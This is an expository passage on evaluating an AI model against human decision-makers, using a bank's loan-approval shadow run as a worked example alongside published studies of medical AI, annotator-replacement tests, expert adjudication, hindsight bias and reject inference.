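Differences in severity among the officers could produce the loan table even if every officer ranked applicants by risk exactly as the model does, whereas a single threshold shared by all the officers could not. Suppose half the applications go at random to lenient officers, who approve 84%, and half to strict ones, who approve 56%. The lenient officers then approve 800 people whom the model declines, and the strict ones decline 600 whom it approves, which matches the table.

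The double reading would miss this because both of its officers approve 70% of applicants. Their disagreements must come from reactions to particular files or from inconsistency. The bank should therefore pick second readers at random from the whole staff. If it also assigns applications to officers at random, it can compare their approval rates.

Large records can reveal occasion noise even when no one has judged the same case twice. *Noise* describes a study of 1.5 million judicial decisions over three decades, in which judges were more severe on days after the local football team had lost. A match result should not affect a sentence, so the difference suggests inconsistency. A bank could similarly check whether its approval rate drops late in the day, provided that the mix of applications does not change with the hour.

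### What noise audits have found

In a noise audit, many people judge the same case independently. *Noise* describes one that a consulting firm ran at an insurance company, working with two of the book's authors. Executives at the company wrote five detailed, realistic cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what claims will cost. Each employee judged two or three cases alone, without knowing the study was about variation. For each pair of judgements of the same case, the researchers expressed the difference as a percentage of the pair's average.

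Most of the company's executives had expected a difference of 10% or less. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. With a 55% difference, one underwriter might ask for $9,500 and another for $16,700. One executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The audit did not require anyone to know the correct premium, so the method is useful to a bank that will not learn for years which borrowers repay. But the audit's 55% measures how far apart two prices are, so it is not comparable with the 14% in the loan example. Two underwriters with very different prices may both be willing to insure the customer. The employees also judged each case only once, so the figures mix lasting differences between people with each person's own inconsistency.

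A 1981 study of judges measured something closer to a yes-or-no decision. According to *Noise*, 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and unanimously agreed to impose a prison term in only 3. Unanimity is a harsh standard for so many people, since even if every judge had a 99% chance of choosing prison, all 208 would do so only about 12% of the time. The sentence lengths show the disagreement more clearly, with an average term of 1.1 years in one case and a longest term of 15 years.

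Clinicians vary widely too. Citing the book, strategy+business reports that radiologists who screen mammograms miss anywhere from zero to more than 50% of breast cancers. If the radiologists at the two ends of that range read the same images, they would disagree on more than half of the cancers. A hospital should not use this as its baseline, because it describes the extremes and leaves out disagreements about healthy women. A radiologist who never misses a cancer may be recalling healthy women far too often.

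A baseline also goes out of date when the rules change. After the US introduced sentencing guidelines in the 1980s, the expected difference in sentence length between judges fell from 17% to 11%, according to a study that *Noise* cites. A bank that clarifies its policy on unstable income partway through a shadow run should measure its officers' disagreement again.

### Testing whether a model could replace a person

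*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. The test is designed for language models that label texts and images in place of people, but a bank could apply it to loan files.

At least three officers decide the same 50 to 100 files. The tester leaves out one officer, say A, and checks on each file whether A or the model agrees with more of the remaining officers. The one that does gets credit for the file, and both get credit if they tie. Suppose A and the model make the same decision on 86 of 100 files, which are all ties. On the other 14, the remaining officers side with A six times, side with the model four times, and split evenly four times. The model gets credit for 94 files and A for 96.

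The model beats A if its share is significantly higher than A's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of using a model. The tester repeats the comparison for each officer, corrects for running several tests, and passes the model if it beats at least half of the officers. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowd workers.

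These margins are too generous for decisions on which people mostly agree. In the loan example, the model and an officer differ on 14% of files. Even if the other officers sided against the model on all of those files, it would trail by only 14 points, which is within the margins for both experts and skilled workers. With enough files, the model would pass no matter how bad its disagreements were. Calderon and colleagues say that the choice of margin can reflect how serious mistakes are, and a bank has good reason to choose a much smaller one.

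*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) ties the margin to how much the humans disagree. The test repeatedly draws three human decisions on each file, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two people. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%. The test doesn't require the same officers to read every file, which makes it more practical for a busy bank.

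If every pair of officers behaved like the two in the double reading, alpha for three officers would be about 0.714, and the test would allow a drop of 0.029. Replacing one officer with the model would lower alpha by about 0.028, to about 0.686. That is only just within the limit, and the model would probably fail because the test requires statistical confidence that the drop is within it. With the same 14% and 12%, the model can therefore be nearly certain to pass one test, given enough files, and likely to fail the other.

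Some evidence suggests that more accurate models are more likely to pass the test. Omar and colleagues checked their test on images with known correct labels, on which human annotators averaged 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But these were easy images, on which people rarely make the same mistake.

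When people do make the same mistakes, a model scores better on both tests by repeating them. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with discrete labels, a model that copies the majority vote gets the best possible score. If most officers underestimate the risk of applicants with many small debts, a model that does the same will score higher than a more accurate one. If a bonus leads officers to approve too many people, a model that approves the same people will pass.

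A pass means even less when the humans hardly agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that gave random labels started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### Errors that averages hide

A model can match the average officer overall and still err in one direction on an important group of applicants. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 applications come from seasonal workers. The officers approve 240 of them, and the model approves only 80, all of which the officers also approved. The model and the officers therefore disagree on 160 of these files, or 40%, and the model declines in every case. Without the seasonal workers, the overall divergence rate would be 12.9% instead of 14%, so the problem is almost invisible in the overall rate. If two officers disagree on 20% of seasonal workers' files, about equally in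 each direction, human inconsistency cannot explain the model's pattern. The pattern may still have a cause other than misalignment, such as the model never seeing the letters in which employers promise to rehire people.

Pooled tests can hide such differences. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used, six trained people scored skin lesions on five features that matter for diagnosing melanoma. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six people when the researchers combined the features. When they tested each feature separately, every model passed the tests for colour features but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border.

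Results can also depend on whose judgement is the standard. Omar and colleagues tested models against 123 people who had rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and correcting for the number of tests. Each test needs enough files from its domain, and a random sample of 100 loan applications would include only about four from seasonal workers. A bank that wants to test this group separately has to name it in the plan before the run starts and have second officers read far more seasonal workers' files than a random sample would contain.

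## Having experts review the divergences

To find out whether the officer or the model was right about a particular applicant, a bank needs adjudication, in which experts read the file and judge the quality of both decisions. The bank can't work this out from how often its officers disagree with one another. Most published examples of adjudication come from medicine, and they show that the verdict can depend on which cases the experts review, what they know about each case and which answers the review form allows.

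### Choosing the files

Experts who review only the 1,400 divergences will miss any mistakes that the officer and the model both made on the other 8,600 applications. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports a study in which pharmacists checked prescriptions with the help of a language model, which warned about 77 of them. The pharmacists accepted 66 of the warnings and overrode 11. An expert panel judged 5 of the accepted warnings to be false alarms and 1 of the overrides to be a mistake. A review of only the overrides would have found one error and missed five. Automation bias may explain some of the five, because the pharmacists had seen the warnings, but two independent decisions can also both be wrong.

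Agreements far outnumber divergences, so the bank can review a smaller share of them and correct for this with weights. A file's weight is the number of applications in its group divided by the number that the experts review. Suppose the reviewers have time for 550 files and consider the model's decision poor in 97 of them:

| Group | Applications | Files reviewed | Weight | Poor model decisions found | Estimated total |
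|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 6,200 | 100 | 62 | 2 | 124 |
| Both decline | 2,400 | 100 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Only the model approves | 600 | 150 | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| Only the officer approves | 800 | 200 | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 10,000 | 550 | | 97 | 604 |

The model would seem to decide badly 18% of the time (97 of 550) without weights, but the weighted estimate is 6% (604 of 10,000). The officers made the same decision in about 40% of those 604 cases, so reviewing only the divergences would have missed them. The estimate for agreements is rough, because two files stand for 124 applications. Even if the reviewers had found nothing wrong in the 100 shared approvals they checked, the true rate of poor decisions among all shared approvals could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 186 applications.

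The bank should also check that the agreements are real. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* sampled medication alerts that physicians had apparently accepted as well as ones they had overridden. Many physicians who appeared to accept an alert had ordered the same drug again later, so the study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. A loan officer might similarly decline an application and approve a nearly identical one two days later.

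### What the reviewers see and record

Two reviewers who did not handle the application should read each file independently. They should see the two decisions in the same format, labelled A and B in random order. For the applicant with three short jobs in two years, the form would show "approve, estimated risk 6%" and "decline, estimated risk 12%". The bank should round the figures, because an estimate of 6.37% would reveal which decision was the model's. After scoring each file, the reviewers can guess which decision came from the model. The blinding has worked if they are right about 50 times in 100, but if they are right 80 times, it has largely failed, and the bank should say so when it reports the results.

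The file should contain only what was known when the officer decided, so it should leave out whether the applicant later repaid. If the officer had read a letter that the model did not receive, reviewers need the letter to judge which decision was better, but telling them who had read it would reveal which decision was the officer's. The bank can solve this by having reviewers score the decisions first, then giving them the rest of the log so they can record why the decisions differed.

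Reviewers should score each decision separately instead of just picking the better one, because both may be poor. They should submit their scores before discussing the case, and the bank should keep those first scores even if the reviewers later change their minds. Otherwise, the bank cannot tell whether two experts agreed independently or one persuaded the other.

The form also needs a short list of reason codes, such as:

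- One side lacked information that the other had.
- One side misread the evidence.
- One side departed from written policy.
- The policy was unclear.
- The two sides estimated the risk similarly but accepted different amounts of it.
- The log was wrong.

Finally, reviewers should be able to answer "both acceptable" or "cannot tell", and the bank should count these answers separately. "Both acceptable" means the reviewer understood the case and would have accepted either decision. "Cannot tell" means the file did not contain enough information to judge, so one of the decisions may have been badly wrong.

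### The Cedars-Sinai study

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) used much of this procedure at Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent care clinic. Patients first answer about 25 questions in an automated chat. An AI system from the company K Health combines the answers with the patient's medical record, suggests diagnoses, and recommends prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions. The comparison was not a true silent trial, because physicians could view the AI's recommendations during the study by scrolling down, and nobody knows how often they did.

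The study covered 461 visits in June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. A visit counted as concordant only if the AI and the physician agreed on the diagnosis group, the medication and its dose, the laboratory tests and the referrals. By this strict standard, they agreed in 262 visits and diverged in 199, or 43%.

Four physicians with at least ten years' experience reviewed all 199 divergent visits and a random 85 of the concordant ones. Two of them reviewed each case independently, each spending about 20 minutes reading the patient's answers, a transcript of the video visit and the physician's decisions. They scored the AI and the physician separately as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their scores for either one differed by more than one level, a third reviewer joined them to discuss the case and seek a consensus,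 but each could record a different final score.

Each of the 85 concordant visits had a weight of 262/85, or 3.08, while the divergent visits had a weight of 1.0 because the reviewers read them all. Zeltzer and colleagues then divided each visit's weight equally among its reviewers. One reviewer's scores for a concordant visit with two reviewers therefore counted as 1.54 visits, and one reviewer's scores for a divergent visit with three reviewers counted as a third of a visit. The weights add up to 461. The weighted results were:

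| | Physician optimal | Physician reasonable | Physician inadequate | Physician potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI optimal | 58.3% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| AI reasonable | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| AI inadequate | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| AI potentially harmful | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The reviewers rated the AI better in 20.8% of visits, the physician better in 11.3%, and the two equal in 67.9%. They rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits, compared with 67.1% for the physicians' decisions. The ties include the 5% of visits in which the AI and the physician received the same poor score, either inadequate or potentially harmful.

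There were many ties mostly because many visits were concordant. If nearly all the differences in score came from divergent visits, as seems likely, the AI was better in about 48% of those visits, the physician was better in about 26%, and they tied in the rest. On the same assumption, leaving out the weights would have raised the AI's share of better scores across all visits from 21% to about 34%, because the reviewers read a disproportionate number of divergent visits.

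#### Reasons for the scores

The researchers summarised the reviewers' reasons in 111 divergent visits where the scores differed and at least one side was inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 71 of these and the physician in 40. The most common reasons for preferring the AI were that the physician had:

- skipped a test or scan, or treated the patient without the evidence to justify it (22.8% of the 111 visits);
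- departed from guidelines, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection (16.3%);
- failed to refer the patient for care in person (15.2%).

In another 4.4%, the physician had overlooked a warning sign, such as eye pain in someone who wore contact lenses.

The most common reason for preferring the physician (8.0%) was that the AI had sent someone to the emergency department unnecessarily, such as a young, healthy patient with COVID-19. In 6.2%, the patient's account had changed between the chat and the video visit, and the physician handled the change better. In 5.9%, the AI had omitted a necessary referral, and in 4.4% its diagnosis did not fit what the physician could see on video.

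The changed accounts and the video findings gave physicians information that the AI did not have, so those cases are weak evidence about the AI's judgement. The referrals are more relevant to misalignment. The AI sometimes sent patients to hospital unnecessarily, while physicians more often failed to refer patients who needed to be seen in person. The AI may have had a lower threshold for referral, but that alone would not explain why it also missed some referrals that the physicians made.

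#### How far to trust the result

The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, because its structured format differed from the physicians' notes. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the data and review the cases. Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic as a joint venture with the company. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led its interpretation. That offers some protection, but it could not remove the effect of any preference reviewers had for the AI from the scores. If reviewers had favoured the physician instead of the AI in 22 of the 461 visits, the AI's lead would have disappeared.

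The experts also often disagreed. A third reviewer had to join in 114 of the 199 divergent visits, compared with 2 of the 85 concordant ones. The study reports a kappa of 0.756 between reviewers, based on their final scores. In the 116 visits with a third reviewer, they gave those scores after discussing the case, so the kappa does not measure how well they agreed independently.

Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, criticises the study for not explaining what these large disagreements were about, how many ended in consensus, or whether the discussions helped the AI or the physicians. He also points out that the AI's confidence was too low for it to give full recommendations in 21% of otherwise eligible visits with complete records. The study excluded these 133 visits. Excluding them is reasonable if the clinic will always leave such cases to physicians, but the results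 do not show how the AI would perform on them. Similarly, a bank that left out the applications on which its model had the lowest confidence would make the model look better than it is.

### One reviewer and a language model

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with a system from Doctronic, a company that has since joined a pilot of automated prescription renewals in Utah. The preprint covers 500 consecutive online urgent care visits in March 2025. The system interviewed each patient by text and wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. A clinician received the note and then saw the patient by video. All the authors own shares in Doctronic.

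A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, compared the system's note with the clinician's. It found that the top diagnoses matched in 81% of visits, and that the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. One physician then reviewed 97 visits in which the model had found no match between the top diagnoses (though 81% of 500 would leave only 95). The physician reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Visits | Share |
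|---|---|---|
| AI better | 35 | 36.1% |
| Clinician better | 9 | 9.3% |
| Same diagnosis after all | 36 | 37.1% |
| Cannot tell | 17 | 17.5% |

The abstract describes the diagnoses in all the remaining cases as equivalent, but they were the same in only 36 of those visits. In the other 17, the reviewer could not decide who was right. If the clinician had been right in all 17, the result would have been 35 to 26 instead of 35 to 9.

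#### The risk of a single reviewer

With only one reviewer, the researchers could not measure how much the result depended on that person's views. At Cedars-Sinai, two experienced physicians often gave very different scores to the same decision, so another physician reviewing the 97 Doctronic cases might well have reached a different count. The researchers also intended to hide which note came from the AI, but found that a reviewer could recognise its style after a few pairs.

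The style matters because the reviewer judged written notes, and clinicians who already have the AI's note have little reason to repeat it. In Hayat and colleagues' examples, clinicians often wrote "See intake" instead of describing the patient's history. One patient had pain in her side and had recently finished treatment for a urinary infection. The AI listed kidney stones and a kidney infection among its possible diagnoses and recommended tests. The clinician wrote "flank pain", recommended ibuprofen and told her which symptoms to watch for. The reviewer preferred the AI's note. Perhaps the clinician's care really was worse, but a reviewer can also mistake a brief note for careless thinking.

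A bank could have this problem if its model produces a full page of reasons and its officers write one line. It should give reviewers equally short summaries of both decisions and have at least two people score every file. If it can't afford two reviewers for every file, a second reviewer should score a random sample so that the bank can estimate how often reviewers disagree.

#### The risk of a language model as judge

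The language model often marked a divergence where the physician found none, as the 36 visits with the same diagnosis show. In one of them, the clinician wrote "viral infection" and the AI wrote "viral pharyngitis", a viral infection of the throat. The language model's instructions were to match a diagnosis with a more specific form of the same diagnosis, but it did not do so here. If these visits count as matches, the agreement rate rises from 81% to about 88%.

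The instructions also made some important differences easy to miss. They gave "leg swelling" and "deep vein thrombosis" as an example of consistent diagnoses. Deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs, so a clinician who recorded only the swelling might have missed the most important fact about the patient. The model had to treat two plans as consistent if one contained everything in the other and more. It is hard to know what 99.2% agreement on treatment means under these rules, especially since the clinicians had read the AI's plan. In one example, the clinician just recorded having gone through the plan from the intake with the patient.

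According to the preprint, people checked randomly selected pairs of notes while the team developed the instructions. But the physician reviewed only visits that the model had marked as divergent, so the review could find false divergences but not false matches.

The researchers call the language model's judgements blinded, but when it scored how similar the notes were, one of its tasks, its instructions said that one note came from Doctronic and the other from a human clinician. The model could probably also have recognised the AI's notes by their style, as the physician did. A language model may rate text that resembles its own more highly, or make the same mistakes as a system trained on similar material.

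A bank that uses a language model as a judge can test for these problems by giving the judge the same pair of decisions in the opposite order, or with false labels, and seeing whether the verdict changes. It can also run a second judge from a different developer, and have people check a random sample of the judge's matches as well as its divergences. Hayat and colleagues recommend using several different models alongside human reviewers.

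### Reviews of overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have long asked experts whether clinicians were right to override prescription alerts. The experts' task is similar to reviewing divergences in a shadow run, except that the clinicians have seen the alerts.

In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018), clinicians at a large teaching hospital had overridden 73% of the medication alerts, and reviewers considered about 60% of the overrides appropriate. That share was 98% for warnings about duplicate drugs, but only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of a patient's kidney function.

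A later study of kidney-related alerts found almost the opposite, according to EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates*. Clinicians overrode every alert, and where the alert recommended a change of dose, reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. But they judged only 12.5% of these alerts appropriate, so a clinician who dismissed every one without reading it would still have been right most of the time. The 2.2% in the study by Nanji and colleagues was for alerts that suggested a different drug, not a different dose, and the hospital used an older system that it had built itself. The difference between the two rates therefore probably reflects the alerts at least as much as the clinicians.

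Reviewers therefore need to score the alert and the response separately. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* describes a framework that does this. It sorts cases into successes, justifiable overrides, failures to follow good advice, and unintended harm caused by the alerts. Reviewers who applied it to 487 alerts about kidney injury agreed 85% of the time on whether an alert was appropriate.

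Results vary too much across the literature for any single figure to be a useful standard. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

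Part of the variation comes from the standard the reviewers applied. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. A pharmacist might consider an override slightly unwise but not worth contacting the doctor about, so reviewers using this standard will find fewer problems than reviewers who check whether the override followed a guideline.

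Yet reviewers within each study usually agreed. Poly and colleagues report kappas from 0.79 to 0.97, far higher than the inconsistent results across studies would suggest. This is probably because each team wrote detailed criteria and revised them until everyone accepted them. Two reviewers who apply the same checklist will usually give the same answer, even if the checklist is wrong. A high kappa between a bank's reviewers therefore shows only that they applied the same standard, which may not serve the bank's aims.

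Harm to patients provides an independent check on the reviewers' criteria. Only five of the 23 studies in that review measured it, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. This suggests that the criteria, though imperfect, identified some dangerous decisions.

### Hindsight

Reviewers who know how a case ended tend to judge the decision by its result. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored diagnostic decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence that gave a good or bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. Scores of 5 or below meant insufficient performance, so the stated outcome could easily determine whether a trainee passed.

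Asking reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the outcome was good, even though those asked said outcomes should not count. Knowing the outcome can also change how a reviewer reads the evidence. According to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, reviewers who know the correct diagnosis overestimate how probable it was when the doctor first saw the patient.

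Suppose the bank's threshold is 10% and its officers approve 100 applicants whose true risk is 8%. About eight of them will default, although the officers were right to approve all 100. A reviewer who sees one of the eight defaults may decide that the applicant's short jobs were an obvious warning.

In a shadow run, hindsight would also bias reviewers in favour of the model. Some of the 800 applicants whom only the officers approved will default, and a reviewer who knows this will blame the officers. The 600 applicants whom only the model approved received no loan, so no defaults can reveal the model's bad approvals.

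The best way to keep a loan's outcome from influencing reviewers is to remove it from the file. If reviewers may already know the outcome, the bank can measure its effect by preparing two copies of some old files, one ending in repayment and the other in default, and giving them to different reviewers. Because the decision and the evidence are the same in both copies, any difference in average scores beyond chance comes from the outcome. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) used this method with 21 anaesthesia cases, changing only how severe the patient's injury was.

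### Scoring by the guidelines

Guidelines make reviewers more consistent, but a decision that follows a guideline can still fail to help the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) describe how pharmacists at a German university hospital checked 647 alerts against reference sources and found 535 (82.7%) correct. The pharmacists then considered each patient's circumstances and judged only 105 of the 535 relevant. For example, an alert might correctly warn that two drugs together can raise potassium levels, but the pharmacists did not consider it relevant if the patient's potassium was normal. A reviewer who used only the reference sources could have blamed doctors for ignoring 430 alerts that were correct but not relevant to their patients.

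Guideline-based scoring may also have helped the AI at Cedars-Sinai. K Health's system included rules based on clinical guidelines, and the reviewers' definition of "optimal" required following guidelines. The AI's advantage was greatest for urinary symptoms, where reviewers preferred it in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. These visits made up about a fifth of the sample but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the AI's overall lead. One of the study's examples of an inadequate decision is failing to order urine tests for a patient with repeated urinary infections. If physicians often skipped those tests, a single rule could explain much of the result. The rule may well be right, in which case the AI deserves credit for following it, but the result would still be weak evidence of better judgement in general.

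A bank can check for this by asking reviewers whether each decision followed the policy and whether it served the bank's aims for that applicant. If the model scores better than the officers only on following the policy, it may be applying the policy in cases where an experienced officer had good reason to make an exception. The bank can also recalculate the result without the cases that depend on one rule. If the model no longer scores better, the bank needs to decide whether it agrees with that rule.

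### Shared training

Reviewers often learned the job the same way as the people they are judging. If the bank's officers underestimate the risk of applicants with many small debts, its senior lenders may do so too, because they trained the officers. They would then mark the model wrong for declining those applicants, and a high kappa would only show that the reviewers share the mistake. Hiding the source of each decision would not help, because the reviewers would still prefer the officer's reasoning without knowing whose it was.

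A model can also share the reviewers' mistakes, especially if it learned from their past decisions. The officer, the model and the reviewer would then all agree, so nothing in the log would look unusual. Even a panel of experts can miss errors that other people find. In the study of prescription checks, the panel first classified three prescriptions as appropriate and changed its mind when the researchers asked it to look again. The pharmacists had caught all three, both alone and with the language model's help.

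The bank can have reviewers from another lender score the same files, then look for kinds of applicants on whom the two groups consistently differ. It can also mix in old loan files without telling the reviewers how those loans turned out. If the loans they call safe defaulted as often as the ones they call risky, their verdicts on new applications deserve little weight. This test works only for applicants the bank approved, so it would miss any mistaken beliefs its reviewers share about the kinds of applicants it has always turned away.

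## Checking against outcomes when the human decision hides them

A bank eventually learns whether borrowers repaid their loans, but it has no such outcome for applicants its officers rejected. Researchers use the term selective labels for outcome data that exist only for cases in which the human chose a particular action. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether they return for trial. Because the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, they can be a poor guide to the rest.

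### Default rates in the loan example

Suppose the bank waits until it knows how all 7,000 of its loans turned out:

| Group | Applications | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 6,200 | 248 | 4% |
| Only the officer approves | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Only the model approves | 600 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Both decline | 2,400 | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 7,000 applicants the officers approved, 368 defaulted, a rate of 5.3%. The model would have approved 6,800 applicants, including the 600 with no outcome. Its default rate would be 3.6% if all 600 had repaid and 12.5% if all 600 had defaulted. The model's rate is lower than the officers' only if fewer than about 18% of the 600 (109 people) would have defaulted.

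The bank might try to avoid the problem by testing the model only on the 7,000 loans with outcomes. The model would have declined 800 of these and kept 6,200, of which 4% defaulted. That looks much better than 5.3%, but the test counts all of the officers' bad approvals and leaves out the 600 applicants whom only the model would have approved. The result would be 4% no matter how many of those 600 would have defaulted.

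The bank also cannot assume that the 600 would default at 4%, like the other applicants the model approved. Officers read these 600 files and declined them, perhaps because of information the model did not have.

### Lending to a random sample

The most direct way to find out is to lend to some of the 600. Suppose the bank picks 100 of them at random, offers them its usual terms, and 10 default. The 95% interval for the whole group's default rate is then about 5.5% to 17.4%. The whole interval is below 18%, so the model's default rate is lower than the officers'. The best estimate of the model's rate is 4.5%, with a range of 4.1% to 5.2%.

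The margin is thin. With 11 defaults instead of 10, the interval would reach 18.6% and the question would still be open.

The model also approves 200 fewer people than the officers, and any lender can reduce its default rate by lending less. If the officers had dropped 200 of their 800 extra approvals at random, they would have had about 338 defaults among 6,800 loans, or 5.0%. The model would beat that rate only if fewer than 15% of its 600 extra approvals defaulted, and the trial's interval includes 15%. A trial of 200 loans with 20 defaults would give an interval of 6.6% to 14.9%, which is barely enough to show that the model chooses better borrowers than the officers when both make the same number of loans.

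The cost of the trial depends on the default rate, which the bank does not yet know. Suppose the bank gains $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on each default, which gives it a break-even threshold of 10%. With 10 defaults, the 100 loans bring in $90,000 and lose $90,000, so the trial costs only its administration. If the default rate had been 20%, as the officers feared, the bank would have lost $100,000. A default can also keep the borrower from getting credit for years. And the bank must wait for the results, which could take longer than the shadow run.

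Making the trial cheaper can undermine it. If officers can veto the worst-looking files, the sample is no longer random. If the bank offers only small loans, more people may be able to repay them. The bank also has to account for applicants who turn the offer down. The model is no longer in shadow mode for applicants in the trial, because its approval is why they could receive a loan.

Researchers rarely have data from such trials. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one run by Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have declined. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the usual way. Both rates are far higher than a bank would tolerate, but the gap shows how misleading approved loans can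 be as a guide to all applicants.

### Randomising who decides

A lender can also choose at random whether a person or a model handles each application. *Rise of the Machines*, a car-lending experiment, used this design. The lender received about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, gave each application a 50% chance of going to the model, and made about 140,000 loans. Because approvals by both people and the model became real loans, the lender could measure both default rates directly. The model's loans earned more and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default.

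This design compares two whole ways of lending, so its results do not show whether the machine or the human was right about a particular applicant. The machine also set interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher. Since most applications did not become loans, the two groups of borrowers may differ partly because of the offers they received, not only because of which applicants each side approved.

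The experiment provides unusually specific evidence about the underwriters' aims. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted a loan for more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competed with other lenders, so they could win more business by approving high-risk borrowers for loans just below this limit. In that range, underwriters made riskier loans at lower interest rates than the machine did. After three years, the machine's loans there had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

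### Reject inference

Lenders more often use the records of approved applicants to estimate whether declined ones would have repaid. This is called reject inference, and each version relies on an assumption about the declined applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues used several versions to train credit models on Monedo's data, then tested the models on the random sample. The last column gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

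| Method | Assumption about declined applicants | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Approved applicants are enough to learn from | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | None of them would repay | 31.4% |
| Label them with a cut-off | A model trained on approved applicants can tell who would repay | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | They are riskier than approved applicants with similar scores, by an amount the lender sets | 24.0% |
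| Reweighting | Approved applicants who resemble them can stand in for them | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | A model can label a carefully chosen few of them | 22.1% |

The last method is the researchers' own, and it improved the results only modestly. Counting every declined applicant as a defaulter gave much worse results than ignoring them. In the loan example, that assumption would put the model's default rate at 12.5% and treat all 600 of its extra approvals as mistakes.

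Kozodoi and colleagues found that reject inference helped more in evaluating a model than in training one. Their method estimates each declined applicant's probability of default, often from the lender's existing score. It then draws a random outcome for each of them from that probability, calculates the model's performance on approved and declined applicants together, and repeats the process until the average settles. When the model was tested on approved applicants alone, the estimate of its AUROC was typically off by 0.12, and this method reduced the error to 0.01. The typical error in predicting the share of bad loans fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

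The result of a shadow comparison can depend on whose probability estimates the bank uses to fill in the missing outcomes. Suppose the model's estimates for the 600 average 6% and the officers' average 20%. With the model's estimates, about 36 of the 600 default and the model's overall default rate is 4.2%, so it beats the officers. With the officers' estimates, 120 default and the rate is 5.4%, so it loses. The random trial provides evidence that doesn't rely on either set of estimates, and its interval of 5.5% to 17.4% includes the model's 6% but not the officers' 20%.

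Most of these methods also assume that the recorded data explain why the lender declined people. This was plausible at Monedo, which had fully automated its approvals, but is much less so where loan officers read letters and talk to applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender whose staff overrode its scores for reasons missing from the data. Their evaluation method became less accurate but was still far better than ignoring declined applicants. Their training method no longer performed best once staff overrode more than roughly 20% to 25% of decisions. Above that level, a method named after the economist James Heckman, which models approval and default together, did better, but it did very badly when there were few overrides.

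#### Applicants whom nobody approves

Reweighting fails for kinds of applicants the bank never approves. If officers decline every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, the bank has no such borrowers to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this is common, because the cases people find easiest to reject never get an outcome.

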